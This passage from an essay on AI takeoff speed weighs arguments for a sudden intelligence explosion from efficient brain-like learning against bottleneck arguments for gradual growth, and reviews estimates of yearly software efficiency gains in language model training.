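The same data center could then run about 400,000 copies at human speed, again assuming that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Carlsmith's range gives 4,000 to 40 million copies. A company would have a large workforce of AI researchers within days of its first success, without needing more chips.

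Other groups could also use such a method. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading laboratories together probably used less than half. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that there would be little warning, and that conventional wisdom might still put such AI thirty years away.

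Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks on perhaps ten H100s. At the speed Grok 4's chips achieved, that is about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 150 times less than the usual estimate of the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. So Byrnes assumes a method that needs much less computation than the usual estimate for the brain, partly because he thinks that estimate is too high. A sudden jump doesn't depend on training needing so little computation, however, since plenty of startups could afford a $1 million run.

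### Whether the comparison is fair

Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping how a newborn's brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and the figure of 10²⁴ doesn't include any of that. Byrnes replies that the brain's whole design has to fit into a small genome. Forethought puts the limit at about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. DeepSeek's model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so a newborn can't have inherited anything like a finished language model.

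It could have passed on an excellent learning method, though, and finding one may have taken immense trial and error. The figure for Grok 4 also leaves out a search, since it covers only the final training run and not the experiments before it. Comparing a lifetime with a final training run is therefore a reasonable way to compare how much compute learning takes once the method exists, but it doesn't measure the compute needed to find the method.

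Current models also know far more than any person. Some of Grok 4's compute went into learning languages, law and chemistry that no individual knows, so the ratio of 500 may exaggerate how wasteful the training was. Byrnes thinks stored knowledge is the wrong thing to compare. He first estimated that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes, then raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized 9,000 books. He thinks people's real advantage is that they can work out tasks they don't understand at first. He may be right, but if people and models are good at different things, the ratio is less useful, because we can't learn how much compute a better method would save by dividing one's compute by the other's.

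It is also unclear whether an operation in the brain corresponds to one on a chip. Byrnes thinks the usual count includes a lot of unnecessary work. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. Similarly, a programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer to imitate a 1990 games console perfectly, although 25-megahertz machines had run good approximations in the 1990s. Copying what the brain computes might take much less computing power than copying its neurons.

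Chips have disadvantages of their own. They are fastest at large, regular blocks of arithmetic, while the brain's signals are sparse and scattered. Chips also calculate much faster than they can fetch data from memory, whereas synapses store and process information in the same place. For this reason, Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, argued that training would take about 1,000 chips, while Byrnes expected one to be enough. Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that a single high-end gaming computer from 2023 could run a human-level AI after a few years of optimization. He thought that if he was badly wrong, the most likely reason was that researchers would miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with more hardware. But even Cannell's 1,000 chips are a tiny part of a large data center, so the overhang would remain.

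### Whether it would arrive suddenly

The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but people have spent decades and billions of dollars studying it without working out how to copy it. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear long after they first become possible. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and argues that an idea that is simple in hindsight can still be very hard to find.

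He also compared the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had gone unsolved despite a $1 million prize. He predicted that language models would help find the new method only as ordinary research tools do, but that is harder to accept now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem. Byrnes says it wouldn't matter much if he were wrong about this, because his concern is what happens after the discovery. Still, more help from language models would probably bring the discovery sooner.

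Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts that a new method might appear but doubts that it would arrive nearly finished. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that developers would first have a weaker version, which they could combine with language models and train on human text. He expects that they would probably run it on a huge cluster long before anyone could make it work on a gaming computer. He points out that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took years of research to reach their present level.

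Greenblatt also reads AlphaZero differently. He estimates that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's took 30 to 300 times as much compute. Whether developers could quickly get that much more compute depends on how much the first human-level version needs. If it trains on ten chips, 300 times as much compute means 3,000 chips, which many companies already have. If it is a thousand times less efficient than the brain, it needs about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as was used to train Grok 4. Nobody could quickly multiply that by 300, so further progress would have to wait for better algorithms or more chips.

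Byrnes replies in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that people experiment far more on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or university group might find the method and bring it to human level with the chips it already has. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he adds that the new method would depend much less on training data than language models do, and that cheap training runs would let researchers test improvements quickly.

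The second reply assumes that training takes little compute from the start, which Greenblatt disputes. The first is plausible, but AI companies are looking for methods worth scaling up. If an early version did anything valuable better than language models, someone would probably train it on a large cluster. For the jump to be as sudden as Byrnes expects, the system would have to look useless until it was almost complete. His argument about imitation gives some reason to expect that, but nobody has built such a system to check.

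### How far software could improve

In Forethought's paper on the software intelligence explosion, Davidson and Houlden estimated in two steps that training could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI takes over AI research.

They first assumed that the AI that takes over would need 10²⁸ FLOP of training, about twenty times as much as Grok 4. That is four orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime of learning takes. They then widened this estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude, because both numbers are uncertain.

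They then listed ways in which learning could become more efficient than a human's:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A better balance between the learner's size and its amount of experience | 10 | 100,000 |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3 | 10 |
| Better-quality material | 3 | 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 | 100 |
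| Going further with what makes some people smarter than others | 3 | 10 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 | 30 |
| Copies that share thoughts directly instead of through language | 3 | 10 |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude, and the high ones to about 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the 14 to 10 because some of the gains might overlap. Adding the two steps gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They mean this as room to make AI more capable with the same training compute, so it doesn't follow that anyone could train a human-level AI with 10¹⁶ times less compute.

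Multiplying these guesses assumes that each gain would still be available after the others. The largest guess comes from Chinchilla scaling, the finding that language model training is most efficient with about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but, at one experience a second, takes in only about 10⁹ experiences in thirty years. If the same rule held for brains, a much smaller learner with somewhat more experience could match the brain using 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute.

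Taken literally, this implies that a model with about half a billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of training would match a human brain, which can't be right. GPT-2 was larger than that in 2019 and fell far short of a brain. The brain evidently learns far more from each experience than language models learn from each token, so we have little reason to think it would gain as much as they do from a different balance of parameters and data. Byrnes also doubts that the rule applies, because the cortex learns so differently from a transformer. Without this factor, the other six still multiply to between three and nine orders of magnitude.

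## The case for gradual growth: some inputs cannot be sped up

Even if software could become many orders of magnitude more efficient, some of the work of finding those improvements may stay slow however many AI systems do the rest. Training runs take months, for instance, and companies have to decide which projects get their chips. People who expect gradual growth think these slow parts would soon limit the overall rate of progress.

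Nathan Lambert named this view in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026. He accepts that models already help to build their successors. But he argues that an explosion also requires the self-improvement loop to run by itself, each generation to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop to lose no efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

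### Why the slowest part sets the pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 days. It goes ten times faster, and no further improvement in the AI's speed can make it go faster than that. Computer designers know this limit as Amdahl's law:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (unautomated share + automated share ÷ speed-up of the automated part)

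| Share of the work AI can't do | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A tenfold speedup is hardly gradual, since a laboratory would do a decade's research in a year. Research would stay near its present pace only if a large share of the work could not be sped up. The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. If programming took almost no time, they would probably do more of it to get more out of each hour of human judgment, so the real limit on the speedup may be somewhat higher.

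The limit also rises if AI keeps learning to do more of the work. Halving the unautomated share doubles the limit, so going from 90 to 95 percent automation raises it by the same factor as going from zero to 50 percent. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI policy research organization GovAI, argues that the feedback loop could overcome hard-to-automate tasks. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

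Automating 26 percent would make the whole at most 1.35 times faster if the other 74 percent went no faster than before. A few more years of similar gains would raise that limit enormously. But an explosion requires the unautomated share to fall close to zero, and the last tasks AI takes over are likely to be the hardest. Some of the remaining time is spent waiting for training runs to finish, which a laboratory can't automate.

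### Rapid progress or slow effects

People who make this argument expect quite different futures. The novelist and futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" compared with nearly any other technology, but no explosion soon. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simple model of this, each gain in AI's ability leads to a further gain only 10 to 20 percent as large. The further gains would shrink toward zero, adding about 11 to 25 percent in total to the progress from other sources, such as more chips.

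*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes Naam's reasons for expecting gradual growth. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of the research process, and diminishing returns mean that faster progress needs exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. That last reason looked weaker by November. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported an acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of it. But Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

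In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect a software explosion to stop early if it starts at all. They grant that the explosion would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input, but they think research also needs experiments, which extra effort can only partly replace. Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. If the figure for AI research is similar, Erdil and Barnett argue, the explosion would end after less than a tenfold improvement. They concede that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

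They also point out that programmers have been automating their own work for years, first with software libraries and lately with AI, without any explosion in research. This fits the opposite view as well as theirs, because automating half of a job at most doubles its speed, so we would expect modest effects until AI can do nearly all of it.

Erdil and Barnett argue more broadly that AI will change the world mainly by doing ordinary jobs. They attribute only about 20 percent of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988 to research spending, and say the economy spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. So they expect companies to use most AI systems outside research. They are skeptical of a sudden takeoff inside a laboratory, and think AI will take over jobs across several years or even decades. But they still expect the economy to accelerate dramatically,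 and think it could eventually grow ten times as fast as today, or faster. At ten times the modern rate of about 3 percent a year, world output would double in less than three years.

They also expect AI to automate much of the ordinary workforce before it can do all of a researcher's job. They judged that only 6 of 14 tasks medical scientists do can be done by abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. But AI researchers do neither, and AI may not master ordinary office work before research. Patel observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Barnett still holds the general argument. *RSI Is the New AGI*, published in June 2026, quotes him as saying that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of self-improving AI.

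In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan focus mostly on what happens after AI improves. They expect its capabilities to keep rising quickly, but they think people and organizations will change more slowly, and that this slower change will determine when society feels the effects. In the earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both transformed society.

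Medicine is one of Kapoor and colleagues' examples. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. If AI made discovery instant, patients would still wait eight years. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to study whether computer simulations or different regulation could shorten the testing.

But slow adoption in hospitals wouldn't necessarily slow AI research. A laboratory can use a new model as soon as training ends, without waiting for other organizations to adapt. Other industries matter to its research mainly because they supply its money and chips. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right that society will adopt AI slowly, even if AI far surpassed human researchers within months.

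### How much training time slows the loop

A more direct obstacle is the time it takes to train each new model, about three months for a leading one. However quickly AI researchers come up with a better design, they can't benefit from the new model until it has been trained. If they find improvements halfway through a run, those have to wait for the next one.

Suppose a laboratory hands over its research to AI today and every training run takes three months. It can finish four runs in a year, one after another. The first uses existing methods, so only the other three can use the AI researchers' discoveries. Davidson and Houlden count roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute as three years' progress. To achieve that in one year on the same chips, the laboratory would have to make each of those three runs ten times as efficient as the one before. By Ho's best guess of the recent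 rate, that is about a year's worth of software progress every three months. This would be hard, but training time alone doesn't rule it out. Fitting ten years' progress into the year would require each run to be about 2,000 times as efficient as the one before, which is far less plausible.

Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory can use efficiency gains to shorten its training runs. If a new method doubles efficiency, the laboratory can double the effective compute of a three-month run, or get the original amount in six weeks. It can also split the gain between more effective compute and a shorter run.

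Efficiency gains used to shorten training runs therefore don't make models more capable. Cutting a run from three months to three days takes a thirtyfold gain, or about one and a half orders of magnitude. If software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, as Davidson and Houlden estimate, a laboratory could do this and still have most of the gain left for better models. But if Erdil and Barnett are right that the improvement would stop before one order of magnitude, a laboratory that used all of it to shorten runs would still need more than nine days per run, and its models would be no more capable.

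The reply also does not apply at the beginning, because the laboratory has to find the improvements before it can use them. If the best methods work only in large training runs, a laboratory that shrinks its runs to save time might lose part of the benefit.

However, a laboratory can improve a model without repeating its main training run. Salvaggio credits many of the past year's gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this later stage of training, a computer checks the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct ones. Better methods for this stage could give the laboratory smarter automated researchers sooner than training a new model from scratch would.

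Training time does rule out the most extreme form of growth, the infinitely many doublings that the simplest model produces when r is above 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that these can't fit into a limited period unless the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. But growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. If four successive three-month generations multiplied software efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, the total gain for the year would be 1,024-fold. A takeoff could therefore be very fast even if training never got quicker, as long as the improvements kept getting bigger.

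### Coordinating thousands of AI researchers

Lambert's biggest concern is that a laboratory won't be able to use all the AI researchers it can run. He describes a researcher who gets much more done by starting to give tasks to three or four AI agents. Some people can benefit from 30 or 40 agents, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to have the same problem. Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas, so the ten-thousandth copy may mostly repeat what others have tried. Naam raises similar doubts about large groups of agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026).

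This kind of problem may not have mattered much in the past. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that methods for dividing up research have usually developed quickly enough that a lack of researchers and equipment was the bigger limit. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are a recent example of such a method. But if automation suddenly multiplied the number of researchers, these methods might not improve fast enough to keep them all usefully busy.

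The case for fast growth already assumes that most of the extra researchers would be wasted. In Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.23 times as fast. If that held at every scale, 10,000 times as many researchers would make it about 16 times as fast. To undermine their forecast, critics need to show that the waste is even worse than this, or that thinking faster helps less than Davidson and Houlden assume.

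AI companies also have to divide their compute among competing projects, and Lambert doubts they will let AI make the largest decisions. So far, AI systems have mostly made small, local improvements using less than $1 million worth of resources a day. He thinks companies are unlikely to give AI billions of dollars' worth of compute to run research from start to finish. Lambert expects this to slow progress only slightly, but considers it important for people who worry about losing control of AI. This limit also depends on companies' choices, and a company might give AI more authority if it thought its competitors were moving faster.

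Even with perfect management, the systems may become harder to improve. Lambert cites what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake", the idea that progress gets harder as science understands intelligence better. The passage Lambert quotes cites a study in which patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. That is weak evidence about AI, since patent numbers also depend on the law and on what companies choose to patent. Lambert has better support from his own field, where he says building a leading language model is extremely complex and becoming more so.

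### Tasks without checkable answers

AI learns fastest when a computer can check its answers, and Lambert thinks too little of AI research can be checked this way. He expects agents to do well at jobs such as lowering a model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project popularized giving agents direct access to chips so they could run such experiments themselves. But people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful.

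The later stages of training involve many goals at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty lies in getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. An agent that improves one score may make the model worse in ways that score doesn't measure. According to Lambert, the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together, which is a different skill from improving a single score.

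Lambert has seen hype about automated research before. During his PhD, from 2017 to 2022, there was great excitement about AutoML, a field that tried to find better model designs and settings automatically, but it never changed how he worked. The comparison is limited because AutoML tools couldn't write programs or design their own experiments. Lambert expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace the top AI researchers any time soon.

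Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their CRUX project measures this gap by testing AI on long, messy tasks, including AI research. In the summer of 2026, it gave agents research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents had to design and run their own experiments and interpret the results without seeing the papers. The human researchers then graded the agents' work.

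The agents handled the engineering, but expert reviewers unambiguously rejected their papers. According to Salvaggio, the agents didn't take in feedback and kept going when an approach was obviously failing. These are serious weaknesses in an AI researcher that has to work alone, because a laboratory could waste much of its compute on bad ideas. They would matter less if a person could stop failing projects, but then some of the research would still depend on slow human work.

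The test can't show how long the weaknesses will last. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly with better models. Patel expects gains on checkable tasks to carry over to other tasks. In Patel's view, GPT-6 is a narrow intelligence, like GPT-3, but does basically everything far better.

Patel could be right even if the gap between AI's ability at open-ended research and its ability at mathematics and coding keeps growing. AI might improve at all of them, only more slowly at open-ended research. To automate AI research, it would only have to become as good as human researchers at choosing questions and abandoning bad ideas, and the agents in the summer test fell far short of that.

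## How fast software efficiency has improved, and what improved it

Several of the arguments so far start from Ho's best guess that software becomes about ten times as efficient each year. The central estimates in the studies behind that guess range from 3-fold to nearly 60-fold a year. Researchers can't observe software efficiency directly, so they infer it from the growth in capability that extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after counting labor and capital. Estimates made this way also include the effects of anything researchers didn't measure, and any mistakes about how much compute a model used.

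### Following the least compute that reaches a fixed score

The simpler of the two main methods for estimating software progress is to pick a level of capability and measure how fast the least training compute that any model has used to reach it falls over time. Hernandez and Brown used this method for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold.

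Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that software's apparent share of progress depends on the performance level used for the comparison. Software looks unimportant if the level is easy to reach, because growing compute budgets soon bring old methods up to it anyway. But if the level is hard to reach, old methods might need an enormous amount of compute to match it, so software looks responsible for nearly all the progress.

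Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median gain across a dozen levels of the index was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward levels with better data was 57-fold a year.

The figures for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. xAI's Grok 3 reached the level with the highest figure first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. The difference arose because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because anyone had invented a huge improvement that week. Ho of Epoch AI gives a similar example, in which GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would make software 244 million times as efficient after a year.

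Because the method always picks the model with the least compute, one underestimate can determine the whole trend. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a 200-fold gain because of errors about a couple of models. Companies often don't disclose their training compute, so important models such as OpenAI's o1 are missing. Recent training also looks more efficient than it is, because developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks and because reasoning models get some of their ability from thinking longer, which uses compute when they run instead of when they train.

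One critic suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models with very large compute budgets. Scher removed both, and the average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought such scattered results showed the method was unreliable. The critic and Scher still made fairly close forecasts for the following year, at about 13-fold and 20-fold respectively.

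Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly developers learn to reach an existing level of capability with less compute. A software intelligence explosion depends on frontier progress, which is how much further the best developers could get with the same compute. Catch-up can be much faster, because a follower already knows the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's model.

### Fitting a statistical model

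In 2024, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model of compute, date and performance to data on 231 language models. This method can include language models that never reached the same score. Epoch AI assumed that a language model's errors in predicting text depend on its size, its training data and a level of software efficiency that improves exponentially. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8 months, a gain of nearly 3-fold a year. The study covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

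The original range for the doubling time of software efficiency was 5 to 14 months, or growth of roughly 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. A later calculation with updated data widened the range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. Compute and software have improved together, so the explanation that compute caused most of the progress fits the data about as well as the explanation that software did.

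Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they used three families of Llama models, because Meta had trained each family with the same methods at several sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

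This estimate of k is based on just 12 models, all from one company. The Llama 2 family alone implies a 4-fold gain a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone implies a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues don't know why the estimates differ. They also assumed that an improvement helps equally at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families in a similar way. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that a model completes 50% of the time. Their estimate was about 3.5-fold a year.

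Another problem with Epoch AI's 2024 model is that it treats every laboratory's software as equally good at any given time. If a laboratory with unusually good methods releases a larger share of the later models, the calculation counts its advantage as progress by the whole field. Ho concedes this and reports Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Laboratories differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models and estimated each major developer's advantage separately. Among smaller models, some developers got the same result with up to 61 times less compute than others. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

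Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by all developers made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, which is equivalent to multiplying its effectiveness by about 3.5 each year. But in their regression, the whole gain had appeared by the first half of 2024. They left out reasoning models, which arrived late that year, so the apparent halt is probably misleading. Still, the result shows that a smooth yearly rate is a poor guide to progress in any particular year.

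### The yearly estimates

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Statistical model, pretraining only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 3 to 3.5 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model, main version | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ordinary regression | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Least compute for a fixed capability | 10 | 2 to 400 |
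| Scher, 2025 | Least compute, plus judgment | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, 2026 | Judgment, including later training stages | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges for Scher's overall guess and Ho's are 80 percent intervals, and most of the others are 95 percent intervals.

Ho doubts that several methods would all point to rapid progress by coincidence. Their agreement is some reassurance, but the studies aren't independent. Several rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates and many of the same models, so an error in that shared data could affect all of them. The table supports a gain of several-fold a year much better than it supports any single number.

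Most of these estimates also cover little of the later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened, because companies publish little about the compute they use there. Ho lists one estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a 10-fold gain on some science and mathematics tests. If the gain from reasoning was mostly a single large step, it would be a mistake to expect another every year.

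### The falling price of running a model

Price is another measure of progress. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected data on the cost of running models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

Prices can fall because software improves, but also because companies cut their profit margins or chips get cheaper. To limit the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score on these models fell 4.6-fold a year. The cost of the same hardware performance fell by 30 percent a year. Adjusting for that leaves a 3.2-fold gain a year, with a 90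 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

That figure covers only models that offered the best score for their price when they came out. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the gain on GPQA Diamond disappeared. They think this is because developers also design models for other things, such as speed. How fast prices fell also depended heavily on the score. Across all models, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

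*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the newest attempt to combine such estimates, gives inference prices half the total weight and three other measures a sixth each. It treats the 3.2-fold gain and the similar rate for pretraining as two measurements of the same trend. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the similarity is a coincidence, since one number is about training models and the other about running them, and that distillation explains most of the fall in prices.

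Meanwhile, the cost of getting the best available score rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and generated longer reasoning. On the same chips, a laboratory could run more AI researchers of a fixed ability each year, but it might be able to run fewer of the best ones available.

### Why a cheap copy doesn't make the frontier cheaper

Tracking the least compute used to reach a given score can overstate efficiency gains if it includes distilled models like DistilBERT. Suppose one company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that sets a new record, and a second company matches its score with 10²⁴ FLOP by distilling it. Counting only the second company's compute gives a 100-fold gain, but the two companies together used slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and neither has a model that beats the record.

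In data from Mertens and colleagues, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fairly low score on the benchmark MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. Nvidia's Minitron 4B set the new minimum. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original. The 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP that Mertens and colleagues list for Minitron 4B appears to cover only the imitation training.

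At the frontier, they found almost the reverse, attributing 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. The compute behind the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which alone could account for the whole rise in scores. But compute's share depends on which models they compare, and GPT-4.5 used an unusually large amount of compute for its ability. Its compute figure is also an outside estimate.

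Byrnes argues that distillation, which trains a small model to copy a large one, can keep lowering the price of reaching a given score for as long as frontier models improve, even if the distillation method doesn't. This was a reply to a reader of Byrnes's essay, who objected that distillation should bring only a one-time gain, after which small models should improve only as fast as large ones. For example, a developer might need 100 billion parameters to reach a certain score by copying Claude Opus 3.5 but only 40 billion by copying Opus 4.5, because a better teacher model makes up for the student model's smaller size.

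Training on AI-generated text can improve even the most capable models when the text is better than what the model would normally write. For example, a laboratory can let a model think about a problem for a long time, then train it to reach the same answer more quickly, without needing a larger model to learn from. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate and still found a 6-fold gain, so distillation probably isn't the whole explanation. But developers often don't reveal which models they distilled, so some may have remained in the estimate.

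### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency grew 10-fold a year, it would have grown nearly a million-fold in that time. But Ho notes that the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. Ho thinks most of it came from better data and part came from a few improvements that help more in larger training runs.

AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the improvement came from better data. Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2, though their designs are almost the same. Llama 2 learned from mostly unfiltered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from huge amounts of material aimed at the skills that people test, much of it written by AI. Millidge also points to what laboratories pay for data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply examples written or checked by people,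 each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as Millidge could tell.

Qwen3 also trained on more data than Llama 2, which takes more compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge admitted relying more on experience than on detailed evidence, and proposed training old and new designs on old and new data, using the same compute, to see whether the change in design or data mattered more.

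*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's site, reports a similar experiment. The experimenters chose a published training recipe and a public text dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, while moving from the GPT-2 recipe to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, gave a 3.7-fold gain.

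The experimenters describe the gains from data and from the recipe as mostly independent, because adding the two effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. But if they were independent, the 12-fold compute gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from the recipe should multiply to about 44-fold. Changing both together gave only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The separate gains are therefore good evidence that data mattered more in these small models, but not an exact division of the total.

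It may not hold for large models either. The biggest runs in the experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 50 million times less than Grok 4. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, but a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. The experiment tested models mainly on fairly easy multiple-choice questions and left out AI-written text, expert-written examples and reinforcement learning. The experimenters also think that better designs have mattered most by making huge training runs possible, which small runs can't measure.

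If better data caused most of the gains, automated researchers might still speed up progress. Ryan Greenblatt observed that many past improvements in data look like ones an AI could find by training small models on different selections of text and keeping the best selection. Millidge was less optimistic, arguing that if laboratories have to pay experts to demonstrate one skill after another, their models still lack the core ability to learn that general AI would need.

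### Better algorithms and better use of chips

Byrnes counts the Transformer and the 2022 Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data as major advances. Apart from those, he thinks better learning algorithms have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, or about 30 percent more efficient a year. He attributes up to a 3-fold gain to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, and less than a 1.5-fold gain to five smaller changes that researchers had tested. He guesses that everything else contributed a 2-fold gain.

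Another reader thought this was too low and listed more than a dozen newer techniques that those tests hadn't covered. One of them, an improved training procedure called Muon, might roughly double efficiency by itself. The reader also noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so its advantage could have come from data. Nobody can tell from the published scores whether it did, because the models differed in both methods and data.

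The NanoGPT speedrun keeps the data the same. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. They have cut the time roughly 30-fold, almost entirely by doing fewer calculations. Faster code and better use of the chips sped up training only about 1.1-fold, although the starting code was already well optimized. The first version used a design much like GPT-2's, so we can treat the result as seven years of progress from 2019, or about 1.6-fold a year.

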